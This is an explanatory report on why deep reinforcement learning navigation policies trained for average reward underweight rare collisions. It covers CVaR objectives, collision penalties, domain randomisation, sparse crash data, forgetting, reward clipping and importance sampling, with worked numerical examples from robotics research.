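# Why risk-neutral deep reinforcement learning policies neglect rare but serious outcomes, and the limits of collision costs and domain randomisation

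## How navigation policies are trained, and the claim about their safety

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network chooses actions, a program scores the results with numbers called rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that its later choices receive higher rewards. Robotics researchers use it to train wheeled robots, drones and cars to navigate without hand-written navigation rules. The trained network, called a policy, maps what the robot senses to what it does next.

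Nearly all deep reinforcement learning for robot navigation aims to maximise average reward. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) at the robotics company NAVER LABS argued that this does little to prevent rare but serious accidents, and that the usual safeguards fall short when the training simulator differs from the world where the robot is used. Their robot is a convenient example of how training works.

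### One training step

The robot has an octagonal body on two driven wheels and learns in a physics simulator to pass a series of waypoints without hitting anything. At each step the policy receives an observation of 190 numbers. The first 180 are range readings, each giving the distance to the nearest obstacle in a two-degree slice around the robot, if there is one within three metres. Six more give the distance and direction of the next two waypoints, and the last four give the robot's current and most recently requested speed and turning rate. The observation leaves out a lot, such as the speed of a moving obstacle or anything hidden behind a cabinet, but the network keeps a memory of earlier observations, which makes up for some of what is missing.

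The policy then outputs an action, two numbers that set the speed (between 0.2 metres per second backwards and 0.6 forwards) and the turning rate (up to 90 degrees per second). The simulator moves the robot for about a seventh of a second and produces the next observation and a reward. Here the reward is mostly for progress, measured as the robot's speed towards the next waypoint, multiplied by up to 1.2 for driving straight. Each step subtracts 0.02, reaching the goal adds 10, and a collision subtracts 10. A robot heading straight for its waypoint at half a metre per second receives 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.02 = 0.58. If it runs into a wall, it loses the progress term and receives −10.02.

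To learn, the program stores each observation, action, reward and next observation in a large memory, and at each update it draws 100 of these records at random to adjust two networks. One, the critic, predicts how much reward will eventually follow from a given action in a given situation. Suppose the critic predicted 40 for the step above, and predicts 41 from the situation the robot reached. The reward plus the slightly discounted new prediction comes to 0.58 + 0.99 × 41 = 41.17, so the algorithm raises the old prediction slightly. If the robot had hit the wall, the sum would have been about 30.6, and the algorithm would have lowered the prediction. The other network is the policy, also called the actor, and the algorithm shifts it towards actions that the critic rates highly. Choi and colleagues' baseline algorithm, soft actor-critic, also adds a bonus for varied actions so that the robot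 keeps exploring, but deep actor-critic methods have this pair of updates at their core, as *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) sets out.

Choi and colleagues trained each policy for 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps, or roughly eight days of driving. During training, a collision could affect the policy only by lowering a reward and, in turn, the critic's predictions.

### Return, and how to weigh the bad runs

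The quantity that the critic predicts is the return, the sum of the rewards from some step t onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the value that Choi and colleagues used, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Murphy (2024) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning* to show why discounting favours quick routes. Discounting shrinks future penalties in the same way, so a collision 100 steps ahead, or about 14 seconds of driving, counts as −3.7 instead of −10.

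The same action in the same situation can lead to different returns because people move unpredictably, wheels slip, and the policy's own choices are partly random. The return distribution describes the returns a policy may get from a given situation and how likely each is. The expected return is the average of that distribution. A quantile marks a position in it. For example, one run in ten ends at or below the 0.1 quantile.

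A risk-neutral method ranks actions by expected return alone, so it cannot distinguish two actions with the same average return, however different their worst cases are. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, give this as the reason for modelling the whole distribution of returns. Maximising expected return is the textbook goal of reinforcement learning, and navigation researchers mostly use it. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*, surveyed more than 100 works on robots that move among people and found that they relied largely on standard risk-neutral algorithms, such as deep Q-networks, proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic.

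A risk-averse method gives bad returns more weight than their probability. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. With q(u) for the u-quantile of the return, CVaR at level x is

$$\text{CVaR}_x = \frac{1}{x}\int_0^x q(u)\,du$$

which is the average of the worst fraction x of returns. At level 1 it is the ordinary average, and the lower the level, the more cautious the policy.

Suppose a robot can take a short route or a long one. Out of ten runs on the short route, nine return 50 and one returns 10, because somebody stepped out of a doorway. The long route returns 44 every time. The averages are 46 and 44, so a risk-neutral method picks the short route. CVaR at level 0.5 averages only the worst five runs, which gives 42 for the short route and 44 for the long one, so it favours the long route. At level 0.1, only the worst run counts, and the values are 10 and 44. NAVER LABS's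 *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021), a plain-language account of the research, illustrates the same reversal with a graph of two policies.

To compute a CVaR during training, the algorithm needs quantiles, and an ordinary critic supplies only an average. Distributional reinforcement learning fills that gap by training the critic to predict the return distribution. (Readers who go to the original papers should watch the notation. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), for instance, applies CVaR to costs and counts from the other end, so that level 0.9 means the worst tenth of runs.)

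### Simulators and the two usual safeguards

A robot that learns by trial and error makes many errors early in training, but in a simulator these hurt nobody. Simulated experience also takes far less time and equipment to collect. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) mentions that Google's RT-1 project needed 13 robots and 17 months to record about 130,000 demonstrations of robots handling objects, whereas current simulators can run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor.

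The drawback is that every simulator is wrong somewhere. Real floors are more slippery than modelled, motors respond late, and sensors fail in patterns that simple random noise does not reproduce. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) list many such differences and warn that a policy may score well in simulation because it exploits them. This report uses "model inaccuracy" to mean any difference between the training simulator and the world in which the policy runs.

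Developers commonly address safety during training in two ways. One is to add a collision cost, a fixed negative reward for hitting something, like the −10 above. It is summed with the rewards for progress, so the algorithm can trade one against the other. A fixed cost also ignores severity. In Choi and colleagues' training, brushing a chair leg incurred the same penalty as a full-speed crash, so although their claim uses the word "serious", their reward did not measure how serious a collision was. NAVER LABS conceded that larger penalties for worse collisions might be more natural. The main alternative to a collision cost is constrained reinforcement learning, which counts collisions or other costs separately and limits the total. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the prevalent formalism in safety research.

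The other common measure is domain randomisation, in which the developer trains the policy across many simulators, with physics, sensors or layouts drawn at random from a chosen range. Developers hope that behaviour that works across the whole range will also work in reality. He and Xu recount that an object detector trained in 2017 only on synthetic pictures, with random textures and lighting, located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. By 2018, they add, a robot arm could push real objects after training with random masses, friction and delays. Both measures are still in common use. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained their navigation policies with a collision penalty and domain randomisation, and added a risk-averse objective.

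### Chance within a world, and not knowing which world it is

A pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van, or the robot's brakes may be weaker than the simulator assumes. The pedestrian steps out on some runs and not on others, and no amount of data will remove that variation. Weak brakes would lengthen the robot's stopping distance on every run, but an afternoon of measurements could show whether they are weak. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, uses the standard terms for these two kinds of uncertainty. The first is aleatoric, meaning chance within a known world, and the second is epistemic, meaning ignorance about which world is the true one. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of a program that plays arcade games. Uncertainty about the next Tetris piece is aleatoric, while the designer's uncertainty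 about which game the program will have to play is epistemic.

The distinction matters because a critic trained in one simulator learns that simulator's return distribution. If simulated pedestrians sometimes step out, the resulting collisions are among the worst returns, and CVaR gives them extra weight. But if the simulated brakes are always strong, the critic has no data on what happens when brakes are weak. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that most work on risk-sensitive methods has dealt with chance inside the environment, not with ignorance about it.

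Domain randomisation treats some of the ignorance as random variation between runs. If the developer draws brake strength at random, for example, the brakes will be weak on some runs. This works only for properties that the developer thought to vary, and only within the chosen range. A stricter approach, usually called robust optimisation, takes a set of plausible worlds and looks for the policy that does best in the worst of them. Rigter points out that this may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to do better in one very unlikely case.

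### The claim and its parts

Choi and colleagues present risk-averse training as safer than training for the average outcome and less conservative than planning for the worst case. They give three reasons for it: robots can hurt people and damage things, some risk measures come with mathematical guarantees of robustness to modelling errors, and the people who use, insure and design robots are risk-averse.

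According to the paper's abstract, most deep reinforcement learning algorithms are risk-neutral and make "no special attempt to shield users from relatively rare but serious outcomes", even though such shielding might reduce performance only slightly. The abstract also claims that, although robots work in very complex surroundings, these algorithms typically include only a collision cost and "some domain randomization" during training to ensure safety when their models are inaccurate.

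As a description of what developers do, this was fair in 2021 and is still largely fair. Rigter wrote two years later that the vast majority of research on such decision problems optimises the expectation, and Groom and colleagues repeated the complaint in 2026, although Zhang and colleagues can by now list a series of risk-sensitive methods for robots, Choi and colleagues' among them. The harder question is whether the practice has the consequences that the abstract implies. That breaks down into four statements:

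1. A policy trained for the highest average return neglects rare but serious harm.
2. Avoiding that harm may cost little performance.
3. A collision cost does not ensure safety when the simulator is inaccurate.
4. Domain randomisation does not ensure it either.

None of these claims follows from the definitions alone. A risk-neutral policy can be very careful if the penalty for collisions is large enough and they happen often enough in training. Because the statement about performance contains a "may", one good example is enough to make it true, but a developer would want to know how often it holds and at what level of caution it stops holding.

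If "ensure" means "guarantee", the claim about the two safeguards is true but not very informative, because hardly any learned policy meets that standard. It is more useful to ask how many collisions remain after a developer has applied a safeguard properly, and whether more of the same safeguard could have fixed the errors that caused them.

Choi and colleagues compare risk-neutral and risk-averse policies in simulation and in a real office. Their experiments provide direct evidence on the neglect of rare harm and the trade-offs of avoiding it. They also provide some evidence on collision costs, since one of the comparison methods uses a heavier penalty. The paper does not test its statement about domain randomisation, a term that appears only in the abstract. All the policies trained in 500 randomly generated layouts with small random changes to the time between actions, which is a mild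 form of domain randomisation, but no policy trained without this variation or with more of it.

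## How maximising an average accepts rare collisions

### Two routes

Suppose a robot can cross a building through a narrow passage or by a detour. The passage is quicker, and a run through it normally returns 12. In 1% of runs, however, the robot hits something there, which costs 100 and brings the return down to −88. The detour takes longer but is free of collisions, so it returns 10.5 every time. The average for the passage is

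$$0.99 \times 12 + 0.01 \times (-88) = 11.0$$

which beats 10.5, so a risk-neutral policy takes the passage. With a collision probability of p the average is 12 − 100p, and the policy switches to the detour only when p passes 1.5%. At 1.4% the robot would have 14 collisions in 1,000 runs, and the passage would still have the better average.

At the original 1%, the detour would lower the average return by 0.5, or less than 5%, and remove every collision. Choi and colleagues mean this kind of trade-off when they refer to "little loss of performance".

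*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a simulation in which a car crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 300, and each step subtracts 1 from the return. The direct route takes 91 steps and passes through twelve hazardous cells. Each hazardous cell carries a 1.2% chance of a crash, with a penalty of 40, so the chance of crashing over the whole route is 13.5%. The safe detour takes 136 steps. The average return is 169.4 for the direct route and 164 for the detour, and the method that maximised average return always took the direct route. It therefore crashed in roughly one run in seven, in exchange for an average return about 3% higher.

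Maximising average return can lead a robot to accept a danger it already knows about. In *A Distributional Framework for Risk-Sensitive End-to-End Planning in Continuous MDPs*, Patton, Jeong and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated robot a mathematical model of its surroundings, so it had nothing to discover. The robot's movements became erratic in a zone between the start and the goal. When they optimised for average return, the robot cut through the zone because that was the shortest path. Under each of three risk-averse objectives, including CVaR, it went round.

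There is less evidence on whether the safer choice usually sacrifices little performance. In *Deep CPT-RL*, Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) trained a simulated robot to cross a crowd of pedestrians, first to maximise average reward. They then retrained the last layer of its network on an objective that gives rare outcomes extra weight, based on a theory of human decisions. The retrained robot had fewer bad outcomes and was only slightly slower. But their reward contained no collision penalty. A collision ended the run, so the robot lost only the progress reward it had yet to earn, at most 1. An explicit penalty might have achieved the same result without changing the objective.

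### What the critic loses

If the collision probability in the passage rises to exactly 1.5%, both routes average 10.5. A standard critic then assigns them the same value, although the robot collides about once in 67 runs on one route and never on the other. Petrik's lecture slides *Safe RL* (2023) illustrate the problem with three ways of controlling pests on a farm, which all average a profit of $1,000 a season but have very different spreads.

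More training does not help, because of how the critic learns. Its predictions have to satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

where Q(s, a) is the predicted return for action a in situation s, and s′ and a′ are the situation and action that come next. One step before the fork, the critic therefore learns from the figure 10.5, whichever route the robot goes on to take. The step before that learns from the result, and so on back to the start. If the program moves each prediction 1% of the way towards the latest result, a collision in the passage lowers the prediction from 10.5 to about 9.5. The next successful run raises it by about 0.02. After several dozen of these it is back near 10.5, and nothing in the number reveals whether it came from steady results or from many good runs and one disaster.

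The recursion works for averages because the average of several averages, properly weighted, is the overall average. An overall median can't be calculated from separate medians in this way. For example, if one situation leads to returns of 1, 2 or 3 and another to 3, 4 or 5, their medians are 2 and 4, and the median of all six returns is 3. If the first set is instead 1, 2 and 9, the separate medians stay the same but the overall median rises to 3.5.

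Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, explain that quantiles and CVaR at one step cannot be calculated from the next step's values alone, and that the calculation generally needs whole distributions. They also prove that, over a fixed number of steps without discounting, exact step-by-step optimisation works only for the average and for exponential utility, which can give bad returns exponentially more weight. Ganguly (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, builds a risk-sensitive learning method on exponential utility.

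An average can hide rare but severe outcomes. On one simulated navigation task in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), policies trained with one algorithm had an average safety cost of 20 per run, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 204. A tenth of 204 is about 20, so nearly all the cost came from those runs.

A distributional critic can tell the two routes apart, but this makes no difference if the policy still chooses the one with the higher average. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) proved in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that distributional methods behave exactly like ordinary ones in many simple settings that use tables or linear formulas instead of deep networks. The policy also needs a rule that uses the extra information, such as CVaR, which would favour the detour here.

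### The objection that the reward is at fault

Expected utility theory gives a reason to doubt Ganguly's claim that optimising expected reward leaves policies "vulnerable to rare, catastrophic tail events". Most work on risk-sensitive methods starts from a similar claim.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions ranks gambles by the average of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain the conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Completeness means that the person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Independence means that if they prefer an apple to a banana, they also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. Continuity means that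 if they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good to them as B.

A person who maximises average utility can be as averse to harm as they like, because their utilities reflect that aversion. Skalse and Abate (2024) mention in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2 million, although the gamble pays more on average. These people still maximise average utility if $2 million is worth less than twice as much to them as $900,000.

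The continuity condition suggests how to set a collision cost. The developer first decides how often the robot could hit something in the narrow passage before they would rather it took the detour. If they say once in 10,000 runs, the time saved, worth 1.5 per run, balances a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, so the collision cost is 15,000. With that cost in the reward, a risk-neutral policy takes the detour at a collision probability of 1% or 0.1%. In the original example, any cost above 150 would have been enough. In the grid example, a crash penalty of a little over 80 instead of 40 would have sent the car round the hazard.

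This also makes the phrase "little loss of performance" awkward. The passage's average of 11.0 includes a deduction of 1.0 for collisions and still beats the detour by 0.5. Someone who accepts the four conditions but prefers the detour must believe that the penalty for a collision should be more than 150. With a penalty that large, the detour has the higher average, so choosing it loses no performance. On this view, the risk-neutral policy chose correctly given the penalty it had, but the developer set that penalty too low.

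As a matter of principle the objection is sound. Anyone who blames the average has to say something about the reward as well.

### Rewards that nobody calibrated

Developers rarely choose a reward by considering break-even probabilities. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that much of the history of rewards has had less to do with what they can express than with how easily algorithms can process them. Petrik calls expected utility powerful but difficult to interpret and optimise. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) describe reward design as notoriously difficult. They cite a study by Knox and colleagues in which a policy that crashes far more often than drunk teenagers do would be acceptable under even the most cautious of the published driving rewards.

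When the collision penalty is too low, a risk-averse objective can partly make up for it. The correction is crude because it gives extra weight to every kind of bad return, including a long delay that harmed nobody. A developer who knows that the penalty is too low could also simply raise it. The reply therefore justifies risk-averse training as a precaution against badly chosen rewards, but it does not answer the objection.

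### What a sum of rewards cannot express

Another reply is that for some aims no set of rewards is correct. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a utility to a whole run, whereas reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, showed that the theorem's four conditions do not guarantee that a utility can take this additive form. Bowling and colleagues identified the missing condition, which is that adding the same first step to two runs may shrink the difference in their values by a discount factor but must not otherwise change it.

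Ordinary risk aversion breaks this condition. Suppose the utility of a run is the square root of its return. A step that earns 10 then adds 3.16 to the utility if the robot had earned nothing before, but only 1.31 if it had already earned 10, because the utility rises from 3.16 to 4.47. An ordinary reward depends only on the current situation and action, so it cannot be 3.16 in one run and 1.31 in the other.

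Skalse and Abate prove a general version. If two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, then their returns are related by

$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a, \qquad b > 0$$

The constants a and b change the scale and the zero point but not the attitude to risk, so no ordinary reward can turn an existing return into any of the standard risk-averse utilities, such as the logarithmic, exponential or quadratic ones. Skalse and Abate trace this to the fact that an ordinary reward always has a best policy that depends only on the current situation, whereas for a risk-averse robot, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on what it has already earned. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026), the best policy for exponential utility also need not be stationary, meaning that it may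 act differently in the same situation at different times.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the theorem has limits. It covers all conceivable runs, including those that a given environment rules out. If situations branch like a tree and never recur, a suitable reward can exist, but the developer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write it, and it would not produce the same behaviour in other environments. Skalse and Abate also require a reward to rank all policies correctly. If only the best policy matters, and it always takes the same action in the same situation, some ordinary reward makes it the best. They defend the stricter requirement on the grounds that training on a robotics problem seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters. That seems reasonable for navigation, where every policy in use is imperfect.

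As a practical remedy, Bowling and colleagues suggest letting the policy observe more. In their example, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty on the variance of the total is large enough, the agent's best plan is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. To do this, its observations must include the number it received.

Ávila Pires and colleagues develop the idea by adding a running total of past rewards, which they call stock, to each situation. The reward for a step can then be the change in the utility of that total. In the square-root example, without discounting, a step that earns 10 would give a reward of 3.16 if the robot's total was 0 and 1.31 if it was already 10, and these rewards would add up to the utility of the whole run. Discounting restricts which utility functions work. This method can also maximise CVaR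 if the total starts at a suitable value. But Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that even with stock, no reward can reproduce an objective that is not an average of some utility.

A cap on collisions is an objective of this kind. For example, a developer might want the fastest policy that has at most one collision in 1,000 runs. Constrained reinforcement learning is designed for objectives like this. Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can violate both independence and continuity, so the question about break-even probabilities may have no answer. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in degenerate cases, no single reward ranks policies the way a constrained objective does. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises the question of whether reasonable objectives ever break the conditions. A defender of expected utility would find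 it strange to accept 0.9 collisions per 1,000 runs but refuse 1.1 however much faster the policy is, though an operator with a legal limit to meet might not.

These limits matter less than the theorems suggest for a robot that should avoid hitting people. A collision happens at a particular step, and a penalty at that step can reflect how bad it is, whatever reward the robot collected earlier. In the two-route example, a penalty of 15,000 fully captures the developer's preference without a running total. The additive form fails when the value of an outcome depends on the rest of the run, or when the developer insists on a cap. Skalse and Abate's result is therefore a good argument for risk-sensitive objectives in those cases, but it does little to show that a risk-neutral policy must neglect collisions. The expected-utility objection also has a gap, because it assumes the collision probability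 is known, whereas a robot in training has to learn from the collisions it happens to have.

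## Why training sees too few serious events to learn from them

Suppose the developer of the two-route robot raises the collision cost to 15,000, and that on one run in 1,000 somebody opens a door into the passage and the robot collides. The passage then returns 12 on a run without a collision and −14,988 on a run with one. Its average return is −3, compared with 10.5 for the detour.

A robot in training has to estimate those averages from its own runs. After 500 runs through the passage, there is a 61% chance that no door has opened. In that case every run has returned 12, and the passage looks better than the detour. If a door does open, and the critic moves its prediction 1% of the way towards each result, the prediction drops from 12 to −138 in one update. The larger penalty has corrected the objective, but the estimate now depends on whether one rare event has occurred. A risk-averse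 objective has the same problem, because the algorithm can only calculate CVaR from returns the robot has experienced.

### How few collisions reach the network

The robot's memory stores each step as a record called a transition. Suppose one transition in 100,000 is a collision. A memory of 5 million transitions, as many as Choi and colleagues' robot produced in its entire training, would hold about 50 collisions. If each update draws 100 transitions, about one update in 1,000 includes a collision. Over 100,000 updates, the algorithm draws 10 million transitions, about 100 of them collisions, so it uses each of the 50 about twice.

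Drawing a collision record twice has little effect. Each draw lowers the prediction for the step just before the impact, when it may be too late to brake, and the lower value then has to spread to earlier steps, one step per update. Every other record is also drawn about twice, but thousands of similar records show an empty corridor, and they all change the network's predictions in much the same way.

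Scarcity also makes any estimate of the risk imprecise. If each of n transitions has a probability p of being a collision, the expected number of collisions is np, and the actual number typically differs from that by about √(np). The relative error is therefore about

$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

With 5 million transitions and a collision probability of 1 in 100,000 per transition, the relative standard error of the estimated probability is 14%. For a hazard that causes one collision per 5 million transitions on average, the error is 100%, and there is a 37% chance that training includes no such collision.

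Robots that learn in cluttered rooms hit things much more often than this, and often enough to learn about walls and table legs. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot with soft actor-critic and a collision cost of 10. In one set-up, it collided 231 times in roughly 50,000 steps. Even after the program discarded near-duplicates, collisions made up 0.28% of its memory, so a batch of 100 records would include at least one about a quarter of the time.

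Unusual hazards are scarce in training, and the shortage is worst for driving, where even ordinary crashes are rare. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated highway traffic modelled on real driving data. The car under test crashed about 1.6 times in every 10 million drives of 400 metres.

### Noise from uneventful driving

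The many other records can also obscure the few informative ones. At each update, the algorithm averages over a batch of data to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network. Records of uneventful driving may contribute nothing to safety on average, but each one still shifts the estimate, and these shifts cancel out only in the long run.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, quantify this noise. They compare the usual gradient estimate with one that sets the contribution of every uneventful record to zero. If a fraction p of the data is safety-critical, the usual estimate has at least 1/p times the variance. When p is 1 in 100,000, the variance is at least 100,000 times as large, and the typical error at least about 316 times as large. This bound is inversely proportional to p. Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential because they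 measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.

The theorem assumes that uneventful data contribute nothing on average and that critical records cause no larger corrections than the rest. Liu and Feng argue that the second assumption roughly holds early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. The theorem probably overstates the problem later in training, because a critic that already predicts uneventful driving well makes only small corrections for it, whereas a collision still causes a large one. Removing the noise doesn't add collisions, so with 50 of them the 14% error remains.

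Liu and Feng point out that a safer vehicle has fewer safety-critical events to learn from, so the shortage gets worse as a policy improves. By the formula above, a policy that has cut its collision rate to a tenth needs ten times as many transitions to estimate the new rate equally well.

### Forgetting

A neural network can also lose what it has learned about collisions. It uses the same parameters for every situation, so thousands of updates on safe driving can also alter its predictions for dangerous driving, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In a table with a separate entry for each situation, the entry for a crash would change only when the robot crashed again. A policy that has forgotten may drift back towards the danger, crash, and have to relearn to avoid it.

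In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) argued that large penalties do not prevent this cycle, because they have no effect once the records of the crashes have dropped out of the memory. They demonstrated the cycle on a toy problem in which a player on a slope earns more reward per step the higher it is, but falls off if it goes too far. A deep Q-network, which takes the action with the highest predicted return, soon learned to stay near the top without falling. With further training, it switched to always moving uphill, and fell.

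Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. Whenever the player falls, the program stores the last few situations before the fall in a permanent danger memory and earlier ones in a safe memory. The fear model trains on equal numbers of situations from both memories, however rare falls have become. The program multiplies the fear model's output by a constant and subtracts the result from the target that the Q-network learns from. On the slope, every player trained this way stopped falling within 14 runs.

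The results on Atari games were less consistent. The fear model raised the score in both Asteroids and Seaquest, but it reduced the number of lives lost in Asteroids and left the rate about the same in Seaquest. The number of steps the model looks ahead also needed tuning. In a pole-balancing task, a fear model that looked only five steps ahead warned too late to save the pole.

Lipton and colleagues do not fully separate the effect of forgetting from that of a penalty that was too weak to begin with. In their slope game, which gives a reward of at most 1 per step, an ordinary network that fell lost only the rewards it would have earned afterwards, whereas the fear model added a penalty of up to 40. Replaying catastrophes more often to an ordinary network did not improve its performance, although it should have if forgetting were the whole problem. Their guarantee that the fear penalty reduces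 reward only slightly also assumes that a good policy rarely comes within a few steps of catastrophe, which is not true of a robot that has to drive through doorways.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence on the role of the memory. In its experiments, a simulated car trained on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Soft actor-critic had a memory of 1 million records. Its success rate on the first task stayed high until about step 1.25 million, when new data had replaced half of that task's records, and then fell. Proximal policy optimisation, which discards its data after each round of updates, could no longer do the first task soon after training on the second began. When the tasks alternated at random, both algorithms did about as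 well on each as if they had trained on it alone, so the networks had enough capacity for all four.

In this experiment the tasks changed, whereas in ordinary navigation training the policy changes and stops producing collisions. The mechanism should be the same, but the experiment can't show how much collision avoidance a navigation policy loses. A memory large enough to hold the whole of training would keep every collision, but their share would still shrink as safe driving accumulated. Forgetting harms nobody in simulation, but it becomes dangerous if training ends before the network has relearned a forgotten hazard from another crash.

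### Clipping and exploration noise

Some common ways of stabilising training shrink the errors that a rare collision produces. The standard training method for deep Q-networks on Atari games clips every reward to between −1 and 1. In the original two-route example, with a collision cost of 100 and a 1% chance of collision, clipping the penalty to 1 would raise the average for the passage from 11.0 to 11.99.

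A robust loss has nearly the same effect. Normally the algorithm corrects a prediction in proportion to its error. The Huber loss, a popular alternative, caps the correction once the error exceeds a threshold, often 1. The prediction Q for the passage then settles where the frequent small corrections upwards balance the rare capped ones downwards:

$$0.99 \times (12 - Q) = 0.01 \times 1$$

This gives about 11.99 again. Raising the collision cost to 15,000 would change nothing, because the correction has already reached its cap. A developer who tries to fix the objective with a larger penalty needs to check that the training code does not cap its effect.

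During training, the robot explores by adding random variation to its actions, so it sometimes swerves into a wall it would otherwise have passed. Developers often switch this variation off when they deploy the policy, and most of these collisions disappear. The replay memory may therefore hold many collisions caused by erratic steering but very few caused by hazards that remain without it, such as a person stepping out from behind a cabinet. The robot learns from the swerves to keep its distance from walls, which makes it more cautious, but it learns little about avoiding people who step into its path.

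### Making rare events common in the simulator

If the simulator has a setting for how often doors open, the developer can raise it and correct for the change afterwards. This is called importance sampling. Suppose the door opens on one run in 10 instead of one in 1,000. A run with an open door then counts 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 times, and a run without one counts 0.999/0.9 = 1.11 times. The average for the passage is

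$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times (-14{,}988) + 0.9 \times 1.11 \times 12 \approx -3$$

as before, but 500 runs now include about 50 collisions.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) introduced an algorithm that sets the rate automatically, simulating rare events in proportion to how much they contribute to the average. In the passage, it would open the door on about 56% of runs. The paper tested it on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once every 1,460 days. The algorithm increased the failure rate to about once every 54 days. Its estimate settled quickly, while the ordinary method's estimate fluctuated and took far longer to reach the same value. Because the rewards could be as low as −10 million, both methods had to start with a learning rate of about 0.00003.

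The method requires the true rate of the event and a simulator that can change that rate. The event must also be independent of the robot's actions. Doors and gusts of wind qualify, but a collision caused by driving too close to a wall does not. Frank and colleagues used the method only to estimate the value of a fixed policy, not to train a better one.

The weights multiply, which becomes a problem in longer and busier simulations. If a run passes 100 such doors, only about one simulated run in 38,000 has no door opening, and that run gets a weight of about 34,000. In reality, no door opens in 90% of runs, so the estimate depends heavily on a handful of simulated runs. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Accelerated Policy Evaluation with Adaptive Importance Sampling* that most earlier methods of this type were designed for small problems and need too much computation for large ones.

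Feng and colleagues largely avoided this by changing the behaviour of only selected vehicles at selected moments. They trained a network to decide when a surrounding vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the car under test. This raised the car's crash rate about 20,000-fold. After weighting the results to correct for this increase, they could estimate the true crash rate from about 91,000 simulated drives as precisely as from 190 million ordinary ones.

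In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues showed that uneventful data can hinder learning. They trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest to the car and rewarded it whenever the car crashed. The network made no progress when trained on all the data, but the same algorithm learned to cause crashes when they discarded the 99.3% of steps in which no crash was close.

In both experiments, however, the trained network was the attacker. Feng and colleagues left training the driving policy to future work, and the same filter may not suit it. A navigation policy earns most of its reward from making progress, so it needs the uneventful steps to learn how to reach its goal.

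### Practising near misses

Liu and Feng (2022) explain in a preprint that a policy learning to avoid collisions needs examples of near misses as well as crashes, because only comparing the two shows which actions helped. Standard training provides few near misses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *SEA-Nav* that near-collision experience is a negligible fraction of the data because a collision ends the run and sends the robot back to the start. When they train a four-legged robot, the simulator can instead return it to its position and speed from about two seconds before the crash so that it can try again. This requires a simulator that can save and restore the robot's exact state.

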